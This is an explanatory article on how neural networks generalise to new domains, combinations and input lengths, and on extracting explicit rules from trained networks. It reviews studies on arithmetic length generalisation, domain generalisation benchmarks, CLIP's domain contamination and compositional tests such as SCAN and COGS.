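# Generalisation across domains in neural networks and the extraction of explicit rules from them

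## What it means to generalise to new kinds of input, and what counts as a rule

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of written instructions. People choose the form of the calculation, which contains many adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure called training changes those numbers until the outputs fit the examples. A network generalises when it also gives good outputs for inputs that were not among the examples. Rule extraction is the attempt to describe what a trained network does in an explicit statement that a person can read and apply. Training does not produce such a statement. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how a network learns, but not what it learns. Researchers have worked on rule extraction since the late 1980s, according to the review *Rule-Extraction Methods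 From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023).

Addition shows how generalisation and rules are connected. Suppose a network trained to add numbers of up to five digits is given two ten-digit numbers. The school method works from right to left. It adds the two digits in each column and any carry, writes the last digit of the result, and carries a 1 to the next column if the result is 10 or more. A network that learned this procedure only has to repeat it over more columns, but one that learned patterns in short sums may fail.

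Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, tested whether small networks trained only on arithmetic could add longer numbers than those they were trained on. Every network scored 100% on new sums of up to five digits. At ten digits, the networks that marked each digit with its absolute place in the input scored 0%. One network that instead encoded the distances between digits scored 99.9% at ten digits, 97.2% at fifteen and 21.3% at twenty. It had clearly learned more than a list of short sums, but not a carrying procedure that works at any length. Later training methods have raised this limit more often than they have removed it. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports that networks usually generalise to two to three times the training length, with high but not perfect accuracy.

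### Where the training data stop

The training distribution is the source of the training examples. It determines which inputs can occur, how often, and with which correct outputs. The test distribution is the source of the inputs used to judge the finished network. For decades, researchers usually shuffled one collection of data and split it at random into a training part and a test part (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*). Such a test is in-distribution, because both parts have the same source. A test is out-of-distribution when its inputs have a different source, as the ten-digit sums do. Most learning algorithms rely on the two sources being the same, but in practice they often differ (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *Domain Generalization*).

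A domain is a family of inputs produced in the same way, such as photographs, sketches, or scans from one hospital. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) formally defines a domain as data sampled from a joint distribution P(x, y) over inputs x and correct outputs y. Domain generalisation means using data from one or more such distributions to learn a function with the lowest possible expected error on another distribution, from which no data were available in training. In practice, the boundaries between domains are less clear than this definition suggests, and Hupkes and colleagues found no precise definition of a domain for text.

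The joint distribution factors as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), where P(x) describes how often each input occurs and P(y | x) describes which output is correct for it. In the addition test, only P(x) changes. The correct answer to a sum does not depend on whether the sum was in the training data, so one rule can cover both short and long sums. If P(y | x) also changes, for instance because two hospitals apply a diagnosis differently, a rule that is perfect in the first hospital gives wrong answers in the second. A failure there is not evidence that the network missed the rule in its training data.

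Tests of generalisation commonly use four kinds of new input. The first looks or sounds different from the familiar examples, such as a pencil sketch of a dog given to a network trained on photographs of dogs. The second combines familiar parts in a new way, such as a blue circle given to a network that has seen red circles and blue squares. Handling such inputs is called compositional generalisation. The third is longer than the training examples, such as a sum of long numbers given to a network trained to add short ones, and handling it is called length generalisation. The fourth requires a different operation, such as a request to translate a sentence or judge whether a review is favourable, given to a language model trained to continue text.

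These kinds overlap, since a ten-digit sum is also a new combination of familiar digits. Hupkes and colleagues, who reviewed 449 papers, use a finer division that includes new languages and new grammatical structures. They also point out that when a large language model's training data are not public, outsiders often cannot tell whether an input was new to the model.

A method that helps a network generalise on one task may not help on a similar one. Jelassi and colleagues found that the distance encoding that extended addition to fifteen-digit numbers brought no comparable improvement in multiplication.

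### The parts of a network

A network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training repeatedly measures the network's error on the examples and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the weights stay fixed.

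The list of numbers at a given layer is the network's representation of the input there. It can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A feature is a direction in that space that stands for one property of the input. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. The representation moved along this direction whenever the Golden Gate Bridge came up, in several languages and in pictures. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its own physical form by claiming to be the bridge.

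Interventions matter because a property can be readable from a representation without anyone being able to show that the network uses it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could read the carries of a sum from the representations of an open language model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. But when Dalton swapped the supposed carry for its opposite, the model gave the answer matching the swapped carry in at most 12.5% of 64 test pairs. Dalton leaves open whether the model computes carries in a more scattered form or the swaps missed the right place.

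In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, in overlapping directions. Each number in a representation can then depend on several properties, so a rule cannot simply be read off entry by entry. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) made the term standard. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two properties, A and B, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single number h = A − B. ReLU applied to h recovers A, and ReLU applied to −h recovers B. The scheme fails only when both properties are present, because h is then 0, the same as when neither is. If each property occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, both occur in one out of ten thousand.

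Superposition therefore causes little error when features are rare, and it fails in the few cases where they occur together. In the same example, a readout without the non-linear step explains only half of the variance of A or B, however rare they are, so a poor score from such a readout does not prove that the feature is absent. These results are exact for toy networks, but in a large trained network the features are usually unknown, and researchers have to estimate them.

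Most of the networks discussed below are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single digits, and assigns each token a vector. It normally also supplies information about the tokens' positions, and the two kinds of network in the addition test differed in this positional information. Each layer adds to a token's vector rather than replacing it, and the literature calls this running total the residual stream.

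Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it computes how relevant the other positions are and adds a mixture of their contents, weighted by relevance, to the local vector. Several of these operations, called heads, run in parallel. A per-position layer, or MLP, then transforms each vector separately. In the notation of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a block receives vectors H, computes U = H + attention(H), and outputs U + MLP(U). After the last block, the network converts the final vector into a score for each possible output token. A circuit is the part of the network that produces one behaviour.

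To write the hundreds digit of a sum, a transformer has to combine two digits from different places in the input with any carry from the columns to the right. *ALTA* (2024) presents a compiler that turns a written program into transformer weights, and its compiled addition program made no errors on sampled sums of 1 to 50 digits. The program needs two more layers than the longer number has digits, and gets them by running the same layer repeatedly. Transformers can therefore represent the rule, and the failures at ten and twenty digits concern whether training finds it.

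### Rules, heuristics and lookup tables

A lookup table stores answers to particular inputs and has no answer for any other input. It is also a poor way to add, because five-digit addition alone has ten billion distinct questions, according to *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026).

A rule is an explicit statement that gives the output for every input in a stated range, seen or unseen. One example is the school method of addition, whose range is all pairs of whole numbers. It works through the columns from right to left. If a column has digits a and b and incoming carry c, which is 0 in the first column, the digit to write is the remainder of a + b + c after division by 10. The outgoing carry is 1 if a + b + c is at least 10 and 0 otherwise.

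A heuristic gives the right output for only part of the input range. For example, the school method of addition becomes a heuristic if the outgoing carry depends only on a + b and ignores the incoming carry. It then fails exactly when a column's digits add up to 9 and a carry arrives. For 45 + 57, it writes 2, then 0, and loses the carry, so it returns 2 instead of 102. With random digits, it is right on about 83% of five-digit sums, 65% of ten-digit sums and 40% of twenty-digit sums, because each extra column is another place where this case can occur. A heuristic always produces an answer on an unseen input, and nothing in the answer shows when it is wrong.

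Trained networks can solve problems by combining many heuristics. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models answered short arithmetic questions. They found individual neurons in the feed-forward layers that responded to simple numerical patterns. One activated for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of all answers in that range. For 226 − 68, small contributions from many such neurons combined to give 158 the highest score. The researchers concluded that the models used neither a proper algorithm nor memorised answers to individual questions.

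When a network makes errors on an exact task, the errors alone do not show whether it learned a wrong procedure or executes the right one unreliably. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that any accuracy below 100% on such a task proves that the network learned something other than the rule. The altered carry rule gives the claim some support, since a procedure that is not addition can still score 83%.

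A network can score perfectly on ordinary tests and still fail on other inputs. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers. All of them sorted random lists of that length perfectly. Some also sorted much longer lists almost without error and others did not, depending only on their starting weights. The networks that failed on longer lists also failed at the training length when the list was a shuffled run of consecutive integers, a case so rare among random lists that ordinary testing never included it.

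### Fidelity and accuracy

Anyone who extracts a rule from a network can score it in two ways. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the rule gives the correct output. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same output as the network, whether or not that output is correct.

Suppose a network gets 85 of 100 test sums right. As a description of the network, the school method of addition has 100% accuracy but only 85% fidelity, because it disagrees with the network on all 15 mistakes. A rule that ignores incoming carries reproduces all 15 mistakes and agrees with the network on 83 of its 85 correct answers, so its accuracy is 83% and its fidelity is 98%. The faulty rule therefore describes this network much better, even though it is a worse way to add.

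Rules with 100% fidelity, such as the rule lists in *NN2Rules* (2022), reproduce all of their network's predictions, including its errors, so they have the same accuracy. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (2020) sensibly recommends aiming for accuracy when the rules will replace the network, and for fidelity when they are meant to help someone understand a network that will stay in use.

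### Why one answer does not give the other

A rule that matched a network over the whole range of interest would let people predict its behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried. A failed transfer test rules out some descriptions of the network. For example, a network that cannot add ten-digit numbers is not carrying out the school method of addition at that length, however well the method fits its answers to short sums.

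A network can nevertheless generalise to new kinds of input before anyone has written down the rule it follows. Gatmiry and colleagues analysed in detail networks that sort inputs far longer than those used in training. Their partial account includes hypotheses about how the two attention layers divide the work, but not yet a procedure that reproduces every output. The gap between generalising and having an explicit rule is wider for large language models. Dalton knows of no work showing that a model trained to reason step by step implements a conventional algorithm.

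An extracted rule can also describe a network only within the training range. For example, the rule that ignores incoming carries might match a network on 98% of five-digit sums but diverge from it on six-digit sums. *NeuroRule* (2026) reports that, on three clinical data sets, rule sets distilled from networks were mostly a little less accurate than the networks on familiar data but more accurate on out-of-distribution data. The rule sets worked well as replacements for the networks, but no longer described them on the inputs that accounted for the higher accuracy.

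To answer both questions about a network, it is therefore best to start by testing transfer to domains, combinations, lengths or tasks withheld from training, because the result determines the range of inputs a rule has to cover. The next step is to extract a rule, either by querying the network or by examining its weights and representations. The rule then needs testing on inputs that were not used to extract it, including some from outside the training range, and where possible by changing the network's internals to see whether the output changes as the rule predicts. Judgement about general capability comes last and depends on what "general" means.

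## Testing a network on a domain it was not trained on

To test whether a network transfers to a new domain, researchers train it without data from that domain and then test it there. The usual procedure is leave-one-domain-out testing, which repeats this for each available domain. PACS, a widely used image collection, contains seven kinds of object in four domains: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train a network on the first three, measure its accuracy on sketches, and then train a new network with a different domain held out. This produces four networks with one score each, so the results describe the training method more than any single network.

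The domains should differ in the ways that the network's inputs will differ in use. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten data sets built around changes that occur in practice. In one, the domains are five hospitals that supplied tissue slides, and in another they are 323 automatic wildlife cameras.

Training also requires choosing settings, such as how much to change the weights at each step, and the test domain must play no part in this choice. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes two acceptable methods. One is to set aside some examples from every training domain and keep the network that does best on them. The other is to hold out each training domain in turn and keep the settings with the best average on the domains left out. Choosing by accuracy on the test domain gives what the paper calls an oracle result, which nobody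 could obtain for a new domain. Some earlier papers did not describe how the settings were chosen, so readers cannot rule out that the test data influenced the choice.

An average over the held-out domains can hide a failure on one of them. The figures in this table are invented:

| Held-out domain | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 96% | 84% |
| Paintings | 92% | 80% |
| Cartoons | 90% | 78% |
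| Sketches | 42% | 74% |
| **Average** | 80% | 79% |
| **Worst** | 42% | 74% |

Method A has the higher average, but method B is safer when the kinds of image that will arrive are unknown. Real results can be just as uneven. DomainNet has 345 kinds of object in six domains, including very simple line drawings called quickdraw. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) lists an average accuracy of 44.0% over the held-out domains for ordinary training, with 63.7% on photographs and 13.9% on quickdraw.

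A network may score poorly on a new domain because that domain is harder, not because it was missing from training. Where the data allow it, Koh and colleagues therefore train a second network on a mixture that includes the test domain. For detecting heads of wheat in regions absent from training, accuracy was 49.6%, compared with 63.3% when the training data included those regions. The difference of 13.7 points is a fair estimate of how much leaving out the regions lowered accuracy. In New York police records, where the task was to predict whether a stopped pedestrian carried a weapon, accuracy differed between groups and places. Training specifically on those with the worst results did not reduce the differences, so the change of domain did not cause them.

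### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Data from the training domains do not determine the correct outputs on another domain. Two functions can give the same answer for every photograph, painting and cartoon, but different answers for every sketch. They then have the same error on any training or validation set from the first three domains, however large. A training method can favour one function over the other only through an assumption about what the domains share, for example that shape identifies a dog in every style. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call these assumptions untestable.

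Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, made the conditions for successful transfer more precise. They considered a source domain S, which supplies the training data, and a target domain T. For tasks with two possible outputs, they proved that every predictor h in a given class satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is the source error, the share of source inputs on which h is wrong. The second term depends on the divergence d between the domains. Two predictors in the class may disagree on different shares of the source and target inputs, and ½ d is the largest difference between these two shares for any pair of predictors. The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint predictor, the predictor in the class for which this sum is lowest.

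The proof takes three steps. On the target, h can be wrong only where the best joint predictor is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and ½ d gives the bound.

People can measure the source error on examples kept out of training. They can estimate the divergence without any correct outputs by training another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it mistakes 40% of the inputs from each domain, the estimate is d = 2 × (1 − 0.4 − 0.4) = 0.4. With a source error of 5% and a λ of 4%, the target error is then at most 5 + 20 + 4 = 29%, where the 20 is half of d as a percentage. This figure is approximate because the exact divergence requires the best classifier from a particular class, and the version of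 the bound for finite samples has an extra term that shrinks as the samples grow.

If the second classifier makes no mistakes, ½ d equals 1 and the bound allows any error. Photographs and sketches are easy to tell apart, so the bound usually cannot be used to predict a score for them. It is more useful for understanding failures. In the earlier example of two hospitals that apply a diagnosis differently, λ is large and more data from the first hospital will not help. Measuring λ requires correct outputs from the target domain, which are unavailable in domain generalisation. Even the divergence cannot be measured until inputs from the new domain arrive.

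### The main remedies

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, pools the examples from all training domains and minimises the average error. Most alternatives add an assumption about what the domains have in common.

Augmentation alters training inputs in ways that should leave the correct output unchanged. For images, it can mean random crops, changes of colour or conversion to grey. A network trained on images of the same dog in many colours is less likely to rely on colour. Augmentation helps on a new domain to the extent that the alterations resemble the differences between that domain and the training domain. A variant called mixup blends pairs of images from different domains, along with their labels.

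Alignment pushes the network towards representations that have the same distribution in every training domain. CORAL penalises differences in the averages and covariances of the representations. DANN trains a second network to guess the domain from the representation, while the main network learns representations that make the guess fail. Both methods are meant to reduce d in the bound, but they can raise λ. Suppose dogs make up 80% of the images in one domain and 20% in another, and the rest are cats. If the representations have exactly the same distribution in both domains, any classifier applied to them labels the same share of images as dogs in both, so its two error rates must add up to at least 60%.

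Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to learn a representation for which the same final classifier is best in every training domain, so that the network ignores clues whose connection with the correct output changes between domains. Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, tests this because the connection between colour and label differs between its domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that IRM scored 70.2% on it and ordinary training 58.5%, but only when they chose the settings on the test domain. When they used validation images from the training domains, both scored about 52%. Colour is still a helpful clue in those images, so choosing settings with them favours networks that use colour.

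Meta-learning simulates testing on a new domain during training. At each step, the method MLDG sets aside some of the training domains and treats them as new. It favours weight changes that reduce the error on the remaining domains and would also reduce it on those set aside.

In pretraining, a network first learns from a much broader collection of data. It is then fine-tuned, or trained further, on the source domains. A common choice is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web. CLIP learned to give an image and its caption similar vectors, so it can classify a picture by comparing its vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Fine-tuning can erase useful features. As Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) explain in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, several recent methods therefore keep the network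 close to its pretrained state, and many average the weights from different points in training or from several runs.

### How the remedies compare with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test system called DomainBed to compare ordinary training with eight alternatives on seven image collections. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method on every test domain. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks. When they chose settings using validation images from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy. CORAL scored 67.2%, mixup 67.1%, and the other six methods between 65.5% and 66.8%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any of the three ways of choosing settings.

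Their version of ordinary training also beat the best earlier results on four datasets, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, for instance. They attribute this to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and acknowledge that the same changes might also improve some competing methods. The result suggests that part of the previously reported progress came from comparing new methods with a weak baseline.

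Koh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with more realistic data. Tumour detection accuracy fell from 93.2% on new slides from the training hospitals to 70.3% at another hospital. CORAL and IRM scored lower there, at 59.5% and 64.2%, although all these hospital results varied by 6 to 8 points between runs. On unfamiliar wildlife cameras, CORAL raised the score from 31.0 to 32.8, still far below the 47.0 that ordinary training reached on familiar ones. Koh and colleagues selected data sets with large drops and left out others where a real change of domain did little harm, so these figures do not show how much accuracy a network typically loses.

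Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got better results when they chose settings using validation examples from the training domains, whereas Koh and colleagues did as well or better using separate, unseen domains. This may be because the WILDS data sets usually contain many more domains, so a separate validation domain is more likely to resemble the test domain.

Both comparisons date from 2020, but ordinary training is still hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a 2025 finding that ERM++, a more thoroughly tuned version of ordinary training, outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. The paper also proves that pooling the data is not the best strategy when the correct output for the same input depends on the domain and the predictor can use information about which domain the input comes from.

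Newer methods have made some gains, but changing the network can raise average accuracy as much. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that ResNet-50 networks average 59.8% accuracy over four datasets with ordinary training, 58.1% with CORAL, 52.2% with IRM and 61.9% with SAGM, a newer method. Ordinary training also reaches 61.9% when a small transformer replaces the ResNet-50, although accuracy on wildlife-camera images drops from 47.2% to 42.0%.

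Published gains can also shrink when someone else repeats the experiment. According to *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026), IB-ERM had a published score of 56.4% on images from wildlife cameras, but a new run of the method scored 50.3%, only 1.3 points above ordinary training. Methods aimed at the worst domain do not always improve results on it. Group DRO gives more weight to the training domains with the largest errors, but in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), its accuracy on the worst held-out domain was 70.0%, compared with 71.1% for ordinary training and 73.1% for mixup.

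The most recent comparison, *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), reports average gains of about two to four points for a new method when the pretrained part of the network stays fixed. When the researchers trained the whole network and held out the photographs in PACS, the new method scored 95.0%, ordinary training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. According to the paper, the network had already learned from similar photographs in pretraining, which left little for any method to improve.

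### When pretraining has already covered the "new" domain

If a network saw millions of sketches in pretraining, sketches are not a new domain for it, even when they are held out of fine-tuning. This matters for CLIP, which recognises objects in sketches and paintings far better than earlier networks trained mostly on photographs. Many researchers took its results as evidence that training on web-scale data makes networks robust to new domains.

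An earlier study removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. But this filtering leaves sketches of other things in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) call this domain contamination in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They estimated that at least 6.4% of the earlier study's filtered images, about 11 million, were renditions, meaning sketches, paintings, clip art and other depictions with simplified textures.

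To remove the whole domain, they labelled 19,000 images from LAION, a public collection of web images with captions, as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They used these labels to train classifiers that sorted about 200 million images. Strict thresholds, set so that about 98% of the images accepted for a category belonged there, left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They cleaned the test sets too, because several also mixed the two domains. Then they trained CLIP models from scratch on different selections of 57 million images:

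| Training images | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Random selection from LAION | 36.99% | 39.58% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |

Training without renditions cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but did not reduce accuracy on natural images. The random selection also contained more ambiguous images, which might have explained the difference, but replacing natural images with clear renditions was enough to restore the accuracy (third row). The filter had 98% precision, so about a million of the "natural" images may have been something else. Any renditions among them would have helped the first model, so the true effect is probably larger than the measured one.

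Some transfer remained, since 17.81% is far above chance with hundreds of possible answers. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that variety in the training data increases transfer. Their CLIP models scored 19.5% on sketches after training almost entirely on natural images. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. A model that had also seen sketches of the tested objects scored 44.3%, so the other styles closed a little under half of the gap. Variety did not help on quickdraw, which Kempf and colleagues link to the models sharing few features and circuits between quickdraw and the other domains.

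Training large models from scratch is expensive, so other researchers have tried to test existing ones. Before any fine-tuning, Teterwak and colleagues measured how similar CLIP's vector for each test image was to its vector for the correct label. After fine-tuning, accuracy was close to perfect for the most similar pairs and could be almost zero for the least similar. Every method they evaluated did poorly on the least similar pairs, including methods with excellent results on the rest. But their measure identifies images that were already difficult for CLIP, which are not necessarily new to it.

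Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet's styles. Its accuracy on sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, but its average accuracy on 33 other data sets also fell, from 51.1% to 45.5%. A model made to forget a domain in this way is therefore a poor substitute for one that was never trained on the images.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 to 57 million images and found evidence against the claim that scale alone made CLIP robust to new styles. At every size, on most rendition tests, the models trained without renditions were only about 40% as accurate as those trained on mixed data. Adding natural images improved performance on renditions somewhat, but adding a small number of renditions improved it much more. Because the ratio was so stable, the same plausibly holds for some newer models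 trained on billions of images, though this is an extrapolation.

Supporters of broad training can reply that including the relevant domains in the training data is a workable solution. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already remarked that the easiest way to classify cartoons is to collect some labelled cartoons. The experiment with mixed data supports this. Including 13 million renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. Models trained on more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. For someone who knows which kinds of image a system will receive, collecting examples of each is probably a better use of effort than a special training method.

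Training data that cover many domains give less assurance about domains nobody thought to include, such as slides from a new hospital. Good scores across the covered domains also do not show that a network has one rule for recognising a dog in any style, because separate patterns for photographs, paintings and sketches would produce the same scores. Even web-scale data leave gaps in familiar benchmarks. CLIP recognised only 12.1% of the quickdraw images before Son and colleagues made it forget anything.

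## Testing new combinations and longer inputs

Anyone who understands the sentence "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this property systematicity in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). On their account, people build both thoughts from the same parts by the same rules, so whoever can form one can form the other. A neural network might learn to handle both sentences or only one, because nothing in its design links them. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that such networks are not plausible models of the mind.

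Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is about what a design guarantees, so a single network that handles both sentences does not refute it. Lake and Baroni (2023) describe two main replies in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. Some critics think human understanding is less rule-like than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed. Others think more elaborate networks can be systematic. Paul Smolensky, for example, showed how vectors can encode the structure of a sentence.

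### SCAN and COGS

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) turned the argument into a test called SCAN. A network reads a command in simplified English and writes the actions that carry it out. For "jump opposite left and walk thrice", the correct output is LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The grammar allows 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and a few rules are enough to translate them all. For example, the output for "x twice" is the output for x written two times.

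They trained recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and update a running summary, and which then dominated machine translation. They tried 180 configurations and held out different sets of commands:

| Commands held out of training | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All that require more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
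| All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

In the last two tests, the networks were trained many times on "turn left" or "jump" on its own, and on every other verb in all its combinations. The scores differ so much because the action LTURN also appeared in the outputs of other training commands, such as "walk left", so the networks could learn how it fits into longer sequences. The action JUMP appeared only in the output for "jump" alone.

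The networks may have failed because they had no evidence that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk", so Lake and Baroni added some combinations with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining combinations rose to 38.3% with 8 different combinations in training, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner that had extracted the rule for "twice" should not need dozens of examples to apply it to a new verb. The networks also made odd errors in the "turn left" test, where they did well overall. One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

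The networks failed on long outputs partly because they didn't stop at the right point. When the researchers forced the best network to produce outputs of the correct length, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2% but still fell steadily as the outputs grew longer.

In a follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), the SCAN researchers tested networks on combinations of words that were left out of training, although the networks had seen the same words in other combinations. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the researchers found considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation in this test, but still concluded that the networks had not learned the rules of composition. Convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, later did better on SCAN, but their errors were also unsystematic.

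Kim and Linzen brought the test closer to natural language with *COGS* (2020), in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. Its 21 kinds of generalisation are broadly either lexical, where a familiar word appears in a familiar structure in which the network has not seen it, or structural, where familiar structures appear in new combinations. An example of the structural type is a phrase such as "the cake on the plate", which might occur only as an object in training but as a subject in the test.

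All three networks that Kim and Linzen tested, including a transformer, did worse on structural generalisation than on lexical generalisation. Lexical generalisation may be an easier problem. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that it amounts to filling fixed templates.

### Training a network to combine

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in 2023 with a method called meta-learning for compositionality. They trained an ordinary transformer on a long series of small languages. In each episode, the network receives worked examples and a new instruction. The examples might show what "skip" means on its own and what "jump twice" means, and the instruction might be "skip twice". Each episode uses a different, randomly generated grammar, so memorising the meanings of words doesn't help, and the network has to learn how to work them out from the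 examples. Its weights stay fixed during testing.

The researchers compared the network with 25 people, who studied 14 examples from an invented language and then answered 10 new instructions. People gave the correct output in 80.7% of cases, and in 72.5% when it was longer than any output in the examples. The most systematic of ten trained networks made no errors when it gave its most probable answers. When the researchers instead drew answers at random according to its probabilities, the network scored 82.4%, and 77.8% on the longer outputs. These scores are similar to the human ones partly because the training deliberately included typical human errors at roughly the rate people made them.

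The method also brought error rates below 1% on the lexical tasks in SCAN and COGS, including the "jump" test. It succeeded with new words and new combinations of words, but not with new sentence structures. For these benchmarks, the researchers created the episodes by swapping the meanings of words of the same type. This gave the network evidence that verbs are interchangeable, which the original test lacked.

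In response to Fodor and Pylyshyn, the study shows that a standard network can become highly systematic with suitable training. This is a strong reply to the claim that networks cannot be systematic, but it does not show that systematicity follows from the network's design. Lake and Baroni also do not claim to explain how people acquire systematicity.

### When a new combination is not a new function

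Tests of composition usually count a combination as new if that exact sequence of parts did not appear in training. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) found that this definition can make a network look much more capable than it is.

The experiment used six operations on strings of letters, called modules. Sort puts the letters in alphabetical order, mode returns the most frequent letter, filter keeps only the vowels, and shift replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet. Concatenate joins two strings, and union lists every letter found in either string, without repeats. A small transformer received a sequence of module names with the input strings and had to output the result.

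The researchers usually trained the networks on a random 80% of the sequences of a given length and tested them on the other 20%. "Direct" networks learned only from final outputs, while "step-by-step" networks also learned to write each module's output along the way. Both kinds were 90% to 100% accurate on new strings when they had seen the sequence in training. On new sequences, direct networks scored between 70% and 100% in some set-ups and almost zero in others.

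The modules sort, mode and filter show why. One sequence applies filter, then mode, then sort. Given "banana", filter leaves "aaa", mode reduces it to "a", and sort changes nothing. Another sequence applies mode, then sort, then filter, and also gives "a". For "pepper", the first sequence gives "e", but the second gives an empty string, because the most frequent letter is p and filter removes it. The two sequences agree on every string whose most frequent letter is a vowel, so a network trained on the first can answer many questions about the second without combining anything in a new way.

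Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences F and F′ composition equivalent over a set of inputs S if F(x) = F′(x) for every x in S. In practice, they ran every pair of sequences on 1,000 random strings and linked two sequences if their outputs matched on at least 1% of the strings. All sequences connected by a chain of links formed one class. They then varied the share of test sequences that had a classmate in the training data. These are the results for direct networks on sequences of all six modules:

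| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy on new sequences |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

In other runs with the same 1% threshold, accuracy was 4% without shared equivalents and 70% with full sharing. The threshold matters a great deal because when the researchers linked only sequences that agreed on at least 95% of strings, the supposedly separate test sequences still had many partial equivalents in training. Accuracy on those test sequences was 84%.

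The 1% threshold can be criticised for the opposite reason. It sorted the 720 possible sequences into only 14 classes, and some classes contain sequences that rarely agree. Keeping classes apart therefore withholds whole families of similarly behaving sequences from training, as well as near-duplicates. The classes also tend to end in different modules, which may make the test harder.

A second experiment avoided both problems by giving each of the six modules its own random table for replacing letters, so that no two sequences computed the same function. On new sequences of two to six modules, direct networks scored exactly 0%, while step-by-step networks were almost perfect. The researchers then added a module that does nothing. Inserting it anywhere leaves the result unchanged, so different sequences could now compute the same function, and the direct networks became almost perfect too.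 The direct networks had evidently learned functions for whole sequences but no reusable version of each module.

Step-by-step networks have an easier task, because each step applies one familiar module to a visible string. They still depend on module coverage, meaning how well the training data cover the positions and neighbours that each module has in the test. Pruthi and colleagues measure the difference in positions as

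D_pos = (1/k) Σ_j D_KL(P_test(T_j) ‖ P_train(T_j))

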